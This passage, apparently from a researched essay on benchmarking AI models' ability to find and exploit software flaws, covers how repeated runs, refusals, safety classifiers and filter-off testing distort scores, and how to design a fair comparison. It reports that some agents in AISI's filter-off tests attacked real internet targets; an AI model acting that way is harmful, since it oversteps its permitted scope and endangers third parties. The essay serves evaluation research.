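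The result also depends on how the tester combines the runs. o3 detected the flaw if one success is enough, but its most common answer was that the code was sound. Counting any success is reasonable for exploits, because a program can run each attempt and pick out the one that works. A person usually has to check detection reports, and in this test would have had to read 28 false ones to get 8 true ones. Extra attempts therefore improve an exploitation score with little downside, but they improve recall only by adding false positives.

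o3 also did much worse when the request contained more code, finding the same flaw in only 1 of 100 runs when Heelan gave it about 12,000 lines. A scaffold that selects the right part of a program could therefore raise a model's detection score several times over without making it better at exploitation. Heelan did not ask o3 to write an exploit, so his test can't show whether exploitation success varies as much.

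In the other reports on the larger sample, Heelan noticed a related flaw that he had not known about. He puts the ratio of useful reports to useless ones at about 1 to 50. In some of its reports on the original flaw, o3 proposed the same inadequate fix that Heelan had proposed, and in others it identified that fix as inadequate.

### Refusals and safety filters

Developers train many models to refuse requests that could help an attacker. Some also add classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers. If a tester counts a refusal as a failure, the score combines what the model can do with what its developer allows:

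reported score = (1 − share refused) × success rate when the model tries

Suppose a model can find 60 percent of the flaws in a test set and can write working exploits for 60 percent of the same set. It refuses 5 percent of the detection requests and 80 percent of the exploit requests, regardless of difficulty. A tester who counts refusals as failures would report 57 percent for detection and 12 percent for exploitation. The model would look much worse at exploitation than at detection, although it is equally capable of both.

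The 12 percent may be the figure that matters to a company offering the model to the public, because it measures what customers can get. It provides little evidence about whether skill at detection and skill at exploitation are linked. In a comparison of several models, different refusal policies could also change the ranking on exploitation even if the models were equally skilled.

Refusals depend on the scaffold as well as the model. In BountyBench, o3 refused in 14.1 percent of its runs in Codex CLI but only 0.37 percent in the custom scaffold. In Codex CLI, o4-mini refused in 11.2 percent of its runs, and none of the other agents refused. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most of the refusals were caused by Codex CLI's built-in instructions, which restrict the agent's functions and require it to be safe.

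Refusals may have lowered Codex CLI's Detect scores more than its Exploit scores. In the final attempts at Detect, it stopped within half a minute on 6 of the 40 flaws with o3 and on 14 with o4-mini. In the final attempts at Exploit, it stopped that quickly only once with each model. Zhang and colleagues do not confirm that these short runs ended in refusals, and Claude Code, which never refused, also had one run that short.

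Refusals can also make two skills look more closely linked. In Forescout's 2026 tests, counting GPT-5.3-Codex's refusal as zero exploits raises the rank correlation between exploits and successful OpenNDS runs from 0.28 to 0.34, even though the test didn't measure how well that model writes exploits.

#### Tests with the filters off

Testers need the developer's cooperation to measure what a model can do with its filters off. The launch tests of ExploitGym ran with the providers' filters off. AISI has a similar arrangement as a trusted testing partner. It says that it disables the developers' cyber classifiers to bring out what the models can do, and that the public uses the models under different conditions. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the label "GPT-5.6 Sol without cyber classifiers" from AISI's report on one set of tests. Readers can tell from such a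 label which version the score describes.

Turning off a classifier does not undo the model's own training, so some refusals may remain. A model may also comply only partly, for example by writing an input that crashes the program but not an exploit. A tester who sees only the final score would record that as a lack of skill.

Testing without filters also carries risks. In AISI's tests, the agents had access to the open internet, and some attacked real targets. Willison was not surprised by the attacks under those conditions, but was surprised that AISI had not isolated the agents from the network. AISI has since changed its test security. Few other groups have both the developers' permission and the means to run such tests safely, so most published comparisons will probably still include some refusals.

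### The design of a fair comparison

A fair comparison of detection and exploitation would use the same flaws for both. For each flaw, the testers need a working exploit, to show that success is possible, and a repaired copy of the software, to reveal false positives. BountyBench has both for its 40 flaws, but its tasks would need changes. The detection task should require the agent to report and explain the flaw but not to exploit it. The exploitation task should supply the flaw's location and cause but leave out the steps of the attack.

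Every model would then attempt both tasks in every scaffold. Peng and colleagues likewise recommend that future tests control for scaffold and effort. The test should include at least one scaffold built by someone other than the models' developers, and it should also include the developers' own tools because many people use them. If one model leads another on detection and trails it on exploitation in every scaffold, the difference is probably due to the models. If the order changes with the scaffold, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, the models alone don't explain the difference.

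Equal budgets are harder to define because the models' prices differ. In BountyBench's custom scaffold, GPT-4.1 exploited 22 flaws for $5.49, while o3 exploited 15 for $195.89. For the same number of attempts, o3 would have cost about 36 times as much, so equal spending would have allowed GPT-4.1 dozens of attempts for each one by o3. A tester could avoid choosing a single limit by reporting how well models find and exploit flaws at several budgets, as AISI does for its simulated network attack. The results would also show whether a low limit hurts finding flaws more than writing exploits.

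Each agent should attempt each flaw about ten times. The tester could then report the average success rate per run and the share of flaws on which the agent succeeded at least once. A flaw that the agent always or never finds needs fewer runs. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing only where results are not yet precise enough.

Testing eight models in two scaffolds, with ten runs on each of 40 flaws, would require 6,400 runs for each task. At BountyBench's average cost per run, the whole test would cost about $11,000, though newer models with budgets as large as AISI's would cost far more. Eight models would still be too few to estimate the correlation across models precisely. The repeated runs would be more useful for comparing individual flaws, since the tester could see whether the flaws a model finds most often are also the ones it exploits most often.

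The tester should record refusals in a separate column for each task. Success should be reported as a share of all runs and as a share of the runs the model attempted, and the test should be repeated with the filters off if the developer agrees. Leaving out refused runs could distort the result if the model refuses mainly on the most dangerous flaws. To compare detection and exploitation, the tester should therefore use only the flaws that the model attempted in both tasks, and list the others separately.
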